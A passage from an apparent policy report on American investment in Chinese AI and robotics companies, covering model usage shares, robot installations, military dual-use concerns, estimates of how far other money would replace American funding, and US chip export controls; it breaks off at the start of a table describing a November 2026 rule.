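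American companies can buy any model they like, and many now use Chinese ones. The best public data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send their work to many models. It counts use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. In July 2026, Chinese models handled about 60 percent of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, according to a Bloomberg report cited in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Quartz (2026) gave a lower figure that month, a peak of 46 percent, up from 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025.

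Price is the main attraction. OpenRouter's Justin Summerville told Quartz that open Chinese models cost 60 to 90 percent less than the top American ones, so the 80 percent discount in the Suzhou example is realistic. Users can also avoid sending their data to China. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many use hosting companies that keep their data in the United States.

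Chinese models still led on OpenRouter in late November. Six of the top nine models were Chinese, and they accounted for 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens OpenRouter handled in one week, while the three American models accounted for 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). But these figures exclude what customers buy directly from the labs or through the big cloud companies, so they greatly overstate the Chinese share of the market.

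Chinese models appear to have a much smaller share of spending than of use. The Lowdown Blog's *US Companies Increasingly Turn To Cheaper Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Vercel, another company that gives developers access to AI models, said DeepSeek had 17 percent of its token traffic in May but only about 1 percent of revenue. DeepSeek therefore brought in about a twentieth as much revenue per token as the other models. Fortune (2026) cites data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending on AI. In July, only 6.1 percent of the customers that bought any AI paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 percent in January, and OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated.

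Cheap Chinese models seem to be taking over a lot of routine work while American labs keep most of the work that customers will pay well for. Victor Su-Ortiz, who does marketing for the Chinese lab MiniMax, says his company's models suit repetitive tasks. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his claim fits the data. It also weakens the complement argument, because factory work is very repetitive.

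The argument can hold even if most tasks go to a Chinese model. Suppose the Suzhou company sends 95 percent of its tasks to the 2-cent model and the hardest 5 percent to an American model that charges $1 per task. If the expansion adds 60 million tasks, the American lab earns $3 million from the 3 million it receives. It loses $1.5 million through the German competitor, leaving a net gain of $1.5 million. Investors should therefore judge whether a company is good for American labs by how much it spends with them rather than how many tokens it sends them.

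Nobody publishes a similar count for Chinese factory-software companies. Most of them can't easily buy American models and have good, cheap Chinese ones available, so it is safest to assume that a company based in mainland China uses Chinese models unless it shows otherwise.

### Robots in Chinese factories

The market that these companies sell to is enormous. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counts industrial robots every year. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) gives its latest figures for China, and the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) gives preliminary ones for the United States:

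| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | 38,000 |
| Change from 2024 | up 20% | up 11% |
| Installed in the car industry | 78,900 | 13,500 |

China installed 59 percent of the world's new robots, about nine times as many as the United States, although its manufacturing output is worth less than twice as much. It already had about 2 million robots at work, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The government's plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main source of growth.

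These numbers measure automation more than AI. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a fixed program, such as a series of welds on a car door, without adjusting to what is in front of them. AI is useful where parts arrive in different positions or the job keeps changing. The 2 million robots are better evidence of a potential market for AI than of its widespread use in Chinese factories today.

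Chinese companies made 55 percent of the robots that China installed in 2025. Foreign makers' sales grew 27 percent, compared with 15 percent for Chinese makers, so Chinese automation still creates plenty of business for foreign companies. But the big foreign makers, such as Fanuc and ABB, are Japanese and European. American firms sell some of the chips and software but few of the robot arms.

Humanoid robots get more attention from investors but have achieved less. In November 2025 China's economic planning agency counted more than 150 humanoid makers and warned of a bubble. The best-known makers have had plenty of Chinese backers. UBTech listed in Hong Kong in 2023, and Unitree raised money in 2025 from funds linked to Tencent, Alibaba, the carmaker Geely and the state-owned phone company China Mobile.

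Yang says that some Chinese companies have decided that legs and five-fingered hands don't work well enough yet, so they sell wheeled robots with simple grippers while they keep working on legs and hands. That seems sensible. An executive at UBTech told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its humanoids were 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only at certain jobs such as stacking boxes.

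Economists have measured the effects of ordinary robots more carefully. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 17 countries, not including China, from 1993 to 2007. They found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker, or about 5 percent over the whole period, which is a lot for one technology.

The early evidence on AI itself is less encouraging. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025) found that American manufacturers tended to become less productive when they first adopted AI, though some later did better than their competitors. If Chinese factories also become less productive at first, the benefits and dangers of funding them will take years to appear.

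### Factories as military strength

The most serious objection to the compromise is that manufacturing capacity wins wars. In 1944 the plant Ford ran at Willow Run, Michigan, was finishing a heavy bomber about every hour. A long war over Taiwan would use up missiles, drones and ships quickly, and the side that could replace them faster would have a large advantage. The US Navy has estimated that China's shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times America's.

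Progress in one Chinese industry also tends to help the others. Chan describes how this works in an aiproem interview, *What the U.S. Misreads About China’s Tech Rise with Kyle Chan*. Electric cars created a huge market for lithium batteries, and the batteries became cheaper, safer and lighter for the energy they hold. Those batteries then improved both electric cars and drones. Some companies work in several of these industries. XPeng, for example, makes electric cars, humanoid robots and drones. An American fund that backs AI for inspecting car batteries can't stop the improvement from being used in drones too.

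An opponent could go further and say that the compromise has things backwards. A chatbot that writes marketing emails does nothing for an army, whereas software that makes welding 5 percent faster would help a shipyard build warships as well as ferries. This objection is especially hard to answer for people who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, think that adoption matters more than having the best model.

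Supporters of the compromise can reply that one investment is tiny next to Chinese industry. The world spends $16.7 billion a year on new industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), which works out at around $30,000 each. If the whole $20 million investment went on robots, it would buy fewer than 700, about as many as China installs in 17 hours.

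The argument that a funded company will make no difference to Chinese manufacturing is good when the money pays for machines and weaker when it pays for an invention. A start-up with a better method of controlling welding robots can sell it to thousands of factories, which is why a venture fund would invest. If the fund tells its limited partners that the company will transform Chinese manufacturing, it can't also use this argument with Congress.

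A more convincing argument is that factories differ, since metalworking, batteries, electronics and shipbuilding are much closer to arms production than most consumer goods. But robot installations in China's metal and machinery industry, one of those closer to arms production, rose 44 percent in 2025, faster than in electronics or cars. A fund that wants to avoid strengthening China's military should ask whether an arms plant would be a natural customer for the product, even if none has bought it yet.

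Some robots can also be used directly in war. During an exercise with Cambodia in 2024, the Chinese army showed off a robot dog with a rifle on its back. Unitree, which makes similar robots, says it does not sell to the military. The maker's intentions may not matter much, because both sides in Ukraine have used DJI camera drones sold in ordinary shops. A robot that can carry a load over rough ground is much easier to put to military use than an arm bolted to the floor of a car factory, so on this point the compromise supports funding the company that makes the arm.

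### Data from the factory floor

Another objection is that robot companies could become frontier labs of a different kind. Language models learned largely from text already on the internet. There is no comparable supply of data on how hard to grip a cable or what to do when a screw slips, so robot makers have to collect much of it by running robots. Companies with more robots at work can improve faster, which helps them sell more robots.

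Yang thinks China's real advantage in humanoid robots is access to factories where companies can test them. Many people expect China to win because it can make the parts cheaply, but she points out that a Chinese supplier would happily sell 10,000 robotic hands to an American company too. Access to factories is much harder to buy. A robot maker needs to put its machines in a working factory, see what goes wrong, adjust them and try again, perhaps a hundred times. Car plants all over China are willing to take part. Tesla has its own plants, but Yang doubts that other American start-ups can find enough.

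If she is right, an American who funds a Chinese robot maker is paying for the part of the process that Americans find hardest to copy. American labs are also interested in robots. Google DeepMind already develops models to control them, so a Chinese company with a good general robot model would be its competitor rather than its customer.

The advantage may be smaller than this, for several reasons. Yang was reporting in September 2025 what people in the Chinese industry had told her, and she thought neither country was clearly ahead on the hardest technical problems. American start-ups also have access to some factories. Figure, a Californian company, tested its humanoid robots at BMW's plant in South Carolina. And most of China's 2 million robots repeat fixed movements, which produce little useful training data. The useful data come from robots that try varied tasks and sometimes fail,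 and China doesn't yet have many of those in real jobs.

The data may not belong to the robot maker. A carmaker that lets a start-up test robots on its production line can insist on keeping the recordings, or share them with several robot companies. An investor therefore has reason to read the start-up's contract with the factory closely. If the contract lets the start-up keep its recordings and train a general model on them, the company is a more valuable investment but also a more worrying one.

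Companies also change their business. Xiaomi started with phones and moved into electric cars, and by June 2026 its language models were among the four most popular families on OpenRouter. Someone who invested early in Xiaomi for its phones, or in ByteDance for its apps, would now own part of a company that competes with American labs. A successful maker of factory software, with many customers and a lot of data, might also come to compete with them.

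### American manufacturers and consumers

A Chinese application company could hurt Ohio's manufacturers even if it bought all its models from OpenAI. Bohan Lou, a venture investor at Chemistry, told Manifold that fighting for their home market makes Chinese companies so lean that they "destroy the local competition" when they go abroad. Automation would lower their costs further and remove one of the few advantages of high-wage countries, which is that they already use machines in place of people.

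*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) estimated that Chinese imports explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. The losses were concentrated in particular towns, where many workers did not find equally good jobs. *What Are the Price Effects of Trade?* (Jaravel and Sager, 2019) estimated that trade with China benefited American consumers by about $400,000 for each job it displaced. That's far more than the job paid, but consumers did not compensate the people who lost the jobs.

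American buyers, manufacturers and AI labs can fare differently. Suppose Americans buy a million water pumps a year from American factories at $100 each. A Chinese pump maker then uses the Suzhou company's software to cut its costs and sells an equally good pump in America for $90. If half of the buyers switch, they save $5 million a year and American pump makers lose $50 million in annual sales. If the Chinese factory runs 150,000 tasks a year on an American model, the American lab earns $15,000.

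The investment would complement American AI labs, but the lab's gain is so small that it could hardly determine whether the investment is worth making. The main reasons to support it are cheaper pumps and the investor's profit, and the main reasons to oppose it are the possible harm to pump workers and the navy.

US trade barriers reduce both effects. Tariffs raise the price of the Chinese pump, and a 2025 rule on car software effectively keeps new Chinese cars out of the American market. In those industries, Americans would gain little from cheaper Chinese production, and American manufacturers would face the competition mainly in countries like Brazil or Indonesia.

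American manufacturers can also gain as buyers. The United States has no large maker of industrial robot arms, so its factories import most of them, and cheaper Chinese robots or parts would help them automate. Cheaper parts would also help American robot companies. This is probably the best case for the compromise, because a Chinese company that makes motors or gears for American robots plainly helps an American industry, whichever AI model the company uses internally.

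But the more useful such a supplier is, the more the United States depends on it. In April 2025, after China restricted exports of certain magnets, Elon Musk said the resulting shortage had affected production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Funding a Chinese parts maker could lower Tesla's costs for years, but Beijing could then withhold the parts in a crisis.

The effects on the four groups for some typical companies look roughly like this:

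| Chinese company | American labs | American manufacturers | American consumers | American security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory software that uses American models | Small gain | Loss where its customers compete with them | Gain from cheaper goods | Depends on which factories buy it |
| Factory software that uses Chinese models | No gain, or a small loss | The same loss | The same gain | Somewhat worse, if its fees fund a Chinese lab |
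| Parts for American robots | Little effect | Gain | Gain, if robots get cheaper | Loss from dependence |
| Humanoid robots with their own AI model | Loss, if the labs sell robot models | Gain for factories that buy them, loss for robot makers | Gain, if the robots work | Loss |

A fund manager can choose among these companies by what they make, where they sell it and whose models they use. A company that makes packaging equipment, sells mostly outside China and pays for American models is a reasonable investment on almost any view, except the view that Americans should not invest in China at all. If the company made ship-welding robots instead, the harm to American security would probably outweigh anything American labs could earn from it.

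## Do Chinese AI companies need American money?

Most arguments for and against funding Chinese AI companies depend on how much those companies would have raised without American investors, which nobody can observe directly.

### The replacement calculation

The effect of a deal on a company is the sum invested, less what other investors would have supplied, plus the value of any help that only this investor brings. The replacement share is the fraction of the money that others would have supplied, so:

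effect = money × (1 − replacement share) + value of the extra help

Suppose American funds provide all of a $100 million round and also introduce the company to customers, which is worth $5 million to it. (The numbers here are illustrative.)

| Replacement share | Money the company would have lacked | Extra help | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| 30% | $70 million | $5 million | $75 million |

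A deal database would record $100 million in both cases, but the deal helps the company five times as much in the second. An investor's non-financial contributions make up more of the deal's effect when its money is easier to replace. The introductions account for a third of the effect at a replacement share of 90 percent, but only a fifteenth at 30 percent.

Those contributions count only to the extent that they are worth more than what a replacement investor would have brought. If Alibaba would have taken the Americans' place and also given the company access to scarce computers worth $20 million, the Americans' extra help is worth minus $15 million. If the replacement share is 90 percent, the company would have been $5 million better off without the Americans.

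The replacement share is usually higher for a fund manager than for Congress, because a ban also keeps out the other American funds.

Replacement investors may also pay less. If American investors value a company at $1 billion including their money, $100 million buys them 10 percent of it. If the next-best investor values it at $800 million on the same basis, the founders have to give up 12.5 percent for the same cash. The company can hire the same engineers either way, so the founders bear most of the loss.

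The effect of losing American money on Chinese AI as a whole depends on where the replacement money would otherwise have gone. Suppose other investors would replace $90 million of a company's $100 million in American funding, but would take $60 million of that from rounds for other Chinese AI companies. The first company would be $10 million short and the others $60 million short, so the replacement share would be 90 percent for the first company but only 30 percent for Chinese AI as a whole.

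If a Saudi fund backs a Chinese AI company with money it would otherwise have invested in France, other Chinese companies lose no funding. There is plenty of such money in principle. The accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion of venture investment worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026).

### Where the money comes from now

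China's central and local governments invest through guidance funds. A government body puts up part of a fund's money, invites companies and banks to supply the rest, and directs the fund towards industries it favors. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja et al., 2024) estimated that government funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, roughly a fifth of it in AI companies.

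Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists another state fund, of $138 billion, that China announced in 2025. Announced sums like this are usually targets. Luong and two colleagues at CSET found that by early 2020, guidance funds had raised about 4.8 trillion of the 11 trillion yuan they had set out to raise. If the new fund raises the same share of its target, it will have about $60 billion.

In China, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent do much of the investing that large venture funds do in America. In its 2024 financial year, Alibaba paid about $800 million for roughly 36 percent of Moonshot, reportedly in part with credits for its cloud computing services. It also develops its own models, and in February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. Alibaba and ByteDance can fund their in-house labs from profits,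 so those labs need no venture capital.

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded. High-Flyer paid for the research, including the models that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. "Money has never been the problem for us," Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024. He said the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, because computing and researchers had become more expensive. *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元* ("DeepSeek reportedly completes its first outside round") (Yang, 2026) reports that the round raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. Liang supplied 20 billion yuan himself, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion.

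Investors in DeepSeek's first round bought into a partnership that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, manages, so they got financial information and first refusal on later rounds, but no votes. They also can't sell for five years. The exception was a state AI fund, which invested 1 billion yuan directly and got votes, but it owns only about 0.28 percent of the company, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) ("DeepSeek's first round closes").

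DeepSeek could hardly have insisted on these terms if it had been short of money. It also investigates the limited partners behind any fund that wants to invest, to keep out unwelcome ones, so an American endowment might not be able to invest even through a Chinese fund.

**Repeated private rounds.** Moonshot has relied on outside investors from the start. The figures up to May come from Long, in *月之暗面启动新一轮融资、剑指300亿美元估值，半年估值翻七倍* ("Moonshot starts a new round at a $30 billion valuation"), and those for July from ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars:

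| Date | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about $0.5 billion | about $4.3 billion |
| January and February 2026, three rounds | $1.9 billion | $10 billion, rising to about $18 billion |
| May 2026 | about $2 billion | more than $20 billion |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |

Moonshot raised about $7.9 billion in nine months. Alibaba and Tencent, which already owned shares, bought more early in the year. The food-delivery company Meituan led the May round, and the state-owned phone company China Mobile joined it. In July Moonshot set out to raise between $1 billion and $2 billion, but investors offered so much more that it took $3.5 billion.

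### Hong Kong listings

Hong Kong's stock exchange has become the main place for Chinese AI companies to raise money from the public. Three of them listed there within about a week in January 2026. Zhao (2026) reports in *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races* that the chip designer Biren raised $717 million, MiniMax $619 million and Zhipu $558 million. MiniMax's shares roughly doubled on their first day, so the company could probably have sold them for considerably more.

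A listed company can raise more money by selling new shares. Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.AI, had a market value of $66 billion by early September, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). At that price, it could raise about $660 million by selling new shares equal to 1 percent of the company, more than it raised in its listing. It would still need buyers and approval from China's securities regulator, whose rules cover later share sales abroad as well as the first.

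Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing around the start of September. China Money Network put the target at $3 billion, and a day later Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, reported $5 billion. The banks include Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank. To list, Moonshot had to take apart its overseas holding company and become a Chinese company, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. American venture funds usually buy shares in the overseas holding company, so the change makes it harder for them to invest privately.

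American fund managers can buy shares in Hong Kong, and the US outbound investment rule exempts listed shares. Some of the money that replaces American venture capital may therefore come from other American investors. If Moonshot listed in Hong Kong, a pension fund that had refused to back it through a venture firm could later own shares in it through an emerging-markets fund.

### How this compares with American funding

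Chinese AI companies raise far less than American ones on every measure, though the size of the gap depends a good deal on what the source counts:

| What the source counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Venture funding for AI companies, 2023 to 2026 | more than $380 billion | barely a tenth of that |
| All venture investment, first quarter of 2026 | $267 billion | $20 billion |

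The figures in the first row come from Stanford HAI, as cited in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) compiles the others from Boston Consulting Group and the commentary service Breakingviews. The rows must use different definitions, since the American total for 2025 alone is three-quarters of the total for 2023 to 2026.

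CIW points out that state guidance funds complicate the comparison. Private funding totals also leave out what Alibaba and ByteDance spend on their own labs. In the United States, Google and Meta spend much more on theirs, so counting corporate spending wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap.

A few very large American deals account for much of the difference. Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026) ("Capital is production capacity") reports that five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, took 73 percent of all American venture investment in the first quarter of 2026. All other American companies raised about $72 billion, or 3.6 times the Chinese total. With the five included, the American total was 13 times the Chinese one. An ordinary Chinese start-up is therefore at a much smaller disadvantage than the 13-fold gap suggests.

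The Chinese figure for 2025 is also out of date. Between January and October 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax raised at least $24 billion, even if DeepSeek's October total of nearly $16 billion includes the money it raised in June. That is about twice what Stanford counted for all Chinese AI companies in 2025, but still much less than the $65 billion Anthropic raised in its May round.

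### Is money scarce?

Alvin Yap argued in Fortune in October 2026 that money is now a bigger threat to Chinese AI start-ups than technology. Policy-driven funds favor older companies, he writes, and early-stage venture capital is only just recovering from a three-year slump. Bad loans elsewhere may limit how much Chinese state banks can lend. Costs are also rising. Memory chips have become more expensive, and employers advertised roughly twelve times as many AI jobs in early 2026 as a year before.

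One of the remedies Yap recommends is borrowing against shares, and he runs the Asian business of EquitiesFirst, which makes such loans. But most of his facts come from other sources, and they deserve a response.

Chinese AI companies have less money than American ones, but that doesn't mean they are short of investors. A company is short of investors if it has a good use for money and can't raise it on reasonable terms. By that standard, the leading labs were doing very well in 2026. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $200 million in April, and in May investors valued the company at more than $20 billion, about 100 times that revenue. Moonshot raised six rounds in nine months, although Egypt Independent reported that Chinese AI companies have a thinner investor base than American start-ups that can raise round after round. In May, Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding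 Fever* (2026) described a "capital frenzy" that also included chipmakers and internet platforms.

Investors can lose interest as quickly as they gain it. Moonshot's valuation in the summer of 2026 was eight times what it had been the previous November. An estimate from that summer of the share of American money that other investors would replace may therefore be too high for a worse year.

Yap is right that no Chinese start-up can spend like Anthropic, but American venture capital could not change that. Even if it had returned in 2025 to its 2018 peak of $17.4 billion, and all of it had gone to AI, it would have closed only about 6 percent of the gap between the two countries' private AI investment.

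Funding for Chinese AI companies was arguably scarce before the boom, but only partly because investors lacked capital. HongShan, formerly Sequoia's Chinese arm, raised about $9 billion in 2022. Jing Yang of The Information told Analyse Asia that by September 2025 it had invested only a quarter of the money. That left nearly $7 billion, much of it American, that HongShan could have invested in Chinese start-ups.

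Yang blames the lack of exits. The Chinese economy did not recover after the pandemic, share prices were low, and in early 2023 China's securities regulator made it much harder to list abroad. Investors who can't see how they will sell are reluctant to invest $300 million or $400 million, so large late-stage deals almost disappeared. HongShan's seed fund did better and had invested nearly half its money. More American money would have done little for late-stage companies in those years, because HongShan already had more than it wanted to spend on them.

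Young companies without a famous founder are the most likely to be short of money today. *The Realities of AI Start-ups in 2025*, a translated Chinese report, counts 1,380 new AI companies in China in the first half of 2025. Few of them can have had as many investors to choose from as Moonshot. Their position is improving, since new Chinese venture funds raised 154 billion yuan ($22.8 billion) in the first five months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Yap. But that money also has to fund biotechnology, chips and other industries.

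### Money on worse terms

Even where Chinese investors replace all of the American money, founders may dislike the conditions attached. *Investing with the Government* (2024), by Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu, tested this with an experiment in China's venture and private equity market. The economists showed fund managers profiles of possible limited partners and randomly varied details such as government ownership. The managers had reason to answer honestly because the experiment would match them with real investors of the kind they preferred.

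On average, private managers disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing managers disliked them most. Their main complaint was political interference in decisions. So if city governments replace American endowments as investors, the best Chinese funds probably lose more than the totals show.

Founders also complain that Chinese investors often insist on the right to make the company, or sometimes the founder personally, buy back their shares if the company doesn't go public by a certain date. A founder who could lose a house may take fewer risks, which matters in AI because the field's most valuable companies began as long shots.

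State money isn't always wasted, however. Beraja and colleagues found that government funds tended to choose AI companies that looked weaker at the start, but that those companies went on to produce more software, and private investors often invested in them after the state did.

### What investors add besides money

Several good studies try to measure how much venture investors contribute besides money. Nearly all of them cover young American companies, so their findings may not apply to Chinese AI companies.

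*Venture Capital and the Professionalization of Start-Up Firms* (Thomas Hellmann and Manju Puri, 2002) uses hand-collected data on about 170 young technology companies in Silicon Valley to compare those that had venture investors with those that didn't. Companies with venture money were more likely to have formal hiring policies and stock option plans. They were also quicker to hire a head of marketing and to replace the founder with an outside chief executive.

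Part of this may be selection, because venture investors may choose companies that were about to mature anyway. The comparison is also with companies that have no venture investor, whereas a Chinese company that loses Benchmark and gains HongShan still has an investor who can advise it to hire a head of marketing.

In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (2016), Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend got around the selection problem by studying what happened to American start-ups that already had an investor when a new airline route shortened the investor's trip. The airline presumably did not choose the route because of the start-up, so any improvement should come from the investor's visits.

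After a new airline route opened, the start-ups produced 3.1 percent more patents, and each patent received 5.8 percent more citations. The chance of a successful exit rose by 1.4 percentage points. The gains came from visits by the lead investor. In a survey, almost 90 percent of the venture investors said direct flights made them spend more time with their companies.

These effects are small, though they measure only the benefit of easier visits, not everything an investor does. They also suggest that distant investors help less. An American firm with an office in Shanghai, as GGV had, could expect to help through visits. A partner who joins board calls from California probably can't help as much as a Chinese investor in the same city as the company.

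David Hsu's *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (2004) comes closest to pricing the extra help investors provide. Hsu studied start-ups that had received several offers for their first professional round, so he could compare what different investors offered the same company. Founders were three times as likely to accept an offer from a high-reputation investor, and they sold those investors shares at a 10 to 14 percent discount.

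If founders accept a 12 percent discount to get a famous investor, they sell shares worth about $114 million for $100 million. They must think the investor's name and advice are worth about $14 million. If other investors would have replaced 90 percent of the money, the deal gives the company $10 million in additional capital and $14 million in help, for a total effect of $24 million. For a young start-up that can easily find other money, the reputation of a firm like Sequoia or Benchmark might matter more than its cash.

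There is less evidence on foreign investors in China, and it is less favorable to them. *Foreign VCs and Venture Success* (Humphery-Jenner and Suchard, 2013) compared Chinese companies with and without foreign venture investors. Having a foreign investor did not by itself make a successful exit more likely, although foreign investors did better when they worked with a local partner. The study covers all foreign investors, not just Americans, and predates today's AI industry. It also measures success by exits, which reflect how well investors did and are weak evidence of how good a company's technology became.

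None of this applies easily to a frontier lab raising billions. Moonshot does not need an investor to introduce it to the press or suggest a stock option plan. DeepSeek's outside investors have no votes, so they have little influence over the company. At this stage a lab mainly wants chips, researchers and customers, and Alibaba can offer computers that no American venture fund can.

The most useful American help for Moonshot wouldn't require an investment. China Money Network reported in September that the company was discussing revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to offer Kimi on their cloud services. Those deals could bring it more American customers than a venture capitalist's introductions would.

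### After the Americans left

American venture investment in Chinese companies fell by most measures from 2018 to 2025, and Chinese start-ups went through terrible years in the same period. But China was also intervening heavily in its own venture market, so it is hard to tell how much the decline in American money contributed.

ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* lists several of the causes. In 2018, Beijing restricted the wealth-management products that supplied the largest share of domestic private funding. In 2021, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), acted against Tencent and Meituan, and forced the ride-hailing company DiDi to leave the New York exchange. The United States also threatened to remove Chinese companies from its exchanges in a dispute over audits. That made the American listings most start-ups had been aiming for much less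 certain.

Counts of new Chinese companies are weak evidence of how much losing foreign investors matters. Databases often learn about a company only when it raises money, so they undercount the most recent years. The Financial Times used one such database, China's IT Juzi, for a widely quoted 2024 report that founders had started 51,302 companies in China in 2018 and only 1,202 in 2023. Some readers attributed the drop to the loss of foreign investors. The 1,380 new AI companies in the first half of 2025 outnumber the start-ups of every kind that the newspaper counted for the whole of 2023.

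To separate the effects of the two countries' policies, a researcher would compare start-ups that had relied on American investors with similar ones that had not. Suppose funding fell 80 percent for the first group and 50 percent for the second. The slump that hit everyone would explain the 50 percent, and the loss of American investors might explain the other 30 points. But even that would overstate the effect of losing them, because Americans had put a lot of money into consumer internet companies, which Beijing cracked down on in 2021.

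There seems to be no good published study of how much the American withdrawal reduced venture investment in China. But *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* (Ke Rong et al., 2024) found that venture investment fell in the markets covered by the antitrust guidelines Beijing issued for internet platforms in 2021. So Beijing's own policy caused some of the decline, but the study doesn't measure how much of the rest was due to the American withdrawal.

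US venture investment in China across all sectors fell by more than three-quarters in 2019, years before the outbound investment rule took effect in January 2025. By then there was little investment left for the rule to stop. American policy could still have scared investors off earlier, through the trade war and the fear of a future ban. But weak exits would have driven many of them out regardless, as they did some Chinese investors.

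In 2023, deals with any foreign investor made up only 3.7 percent of the value of Chinese AI deals, according to PitchBook. The Chinese labs that now worry Washington did much of their catching up between then and July 2026 with almost no American venture capital, so it evidently wasn't essential. They might be further ahead with it, however, and funding data leave out the start-ups that failed in 2022 because they couldn't find an investor.

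### Rough replacement shares

The evidence is too thin to estimate a replacement share precisely, but it does support very different guesses for different companies. Here is what a $20 million American investment might have been worth to three of them in late 2026:

| Company | Replacement share | Extra help | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab in a late round | 95 to 100% | almost nothing | up to $1 million |
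| Well-known robot maker | about 90% | $1 million | $3 million |
| Young start-up with no other firm offer | about 50% | $3 million | $13 million |

The first guess is based on the terms DeepSeek was able to impose and on Moonshot's July round, in which investors offered at least $1.5 billion more than the company sought. It is also consistent with the 95 percent used in the earlier calculation about an intelligence explosion. Robot makers had almost as many willing backers. Bernard Leong, the host of Analyse Asia, had heard of one in 2025 that raised about $200 million before building a product.

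The third guess is the least certain. A start-up with no other offer today may get one in three months, or it may run out of money first. The estimate of the help's value comes from Hsu's discount, which American founders accepted to get American investors. A Chinese founder who sells only in China might not accept it.

For Chinese AI as a whole, all three shares should be lower, because some of the replacement money would come from other Chinese AI companies. If Tencent fills a $20 million gap at Moonshot with money it had set aside for a robotics start-up, Moonshot loses nothing, but the robotics start-up has to look for another investor. A ban that covered only frontier labs could therefore mostly affect companies it wasn't intended to affect.

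## Do chip controls already do the work?

US export controls already limit how much compute a Chinese AI company can get. People draw opposite conclusions from this about investment.

If Chinese labs can't get more chips at any price, American money is fairly harmless, because a lab would have little use for another $20 million. Investment limits would then add little to the chip controls. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his problem was the chip ban rather than money. But a lab can often get chips if it pays enough. It can rent them in Malaysia, buy smuggled ones or pay a Chinese manufacturer for a substitute. If Chinese labs get around the controls this way, the United States undermines its own policy by letting American investors fund them.

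The answer depends on what a Chinese lab can buy with its next dollar, and a new US rule changed that in November 2026.

### How the controls developed

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower connections to other chips, which it could legally sell in China until the bureau tightened the limits a year later. The bureau added controls on more chipmaking tools and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, in December 2024, according to the law firm Covington (2024).

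In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip sales worldwide, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began judging applications case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they still needed a licence to supply companies with Chinese parents, wherever those companies operated. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies might have used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence.

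These rules all covered shipping chips, not renting out access to them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese lab that could not buy an H100 for its building in Beijing could therefore lawfully rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

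### The November 2026 rule

The rule limiting China's remote access to AI chips overseas took effect on November 19, 2026. Unusually, the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Treasury also runs the outbound investment rule, so it now has a role in both chip controls and investment policy.

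The main requirements are these:

| Who needs a licence | For what | From when |
|---|---|---|
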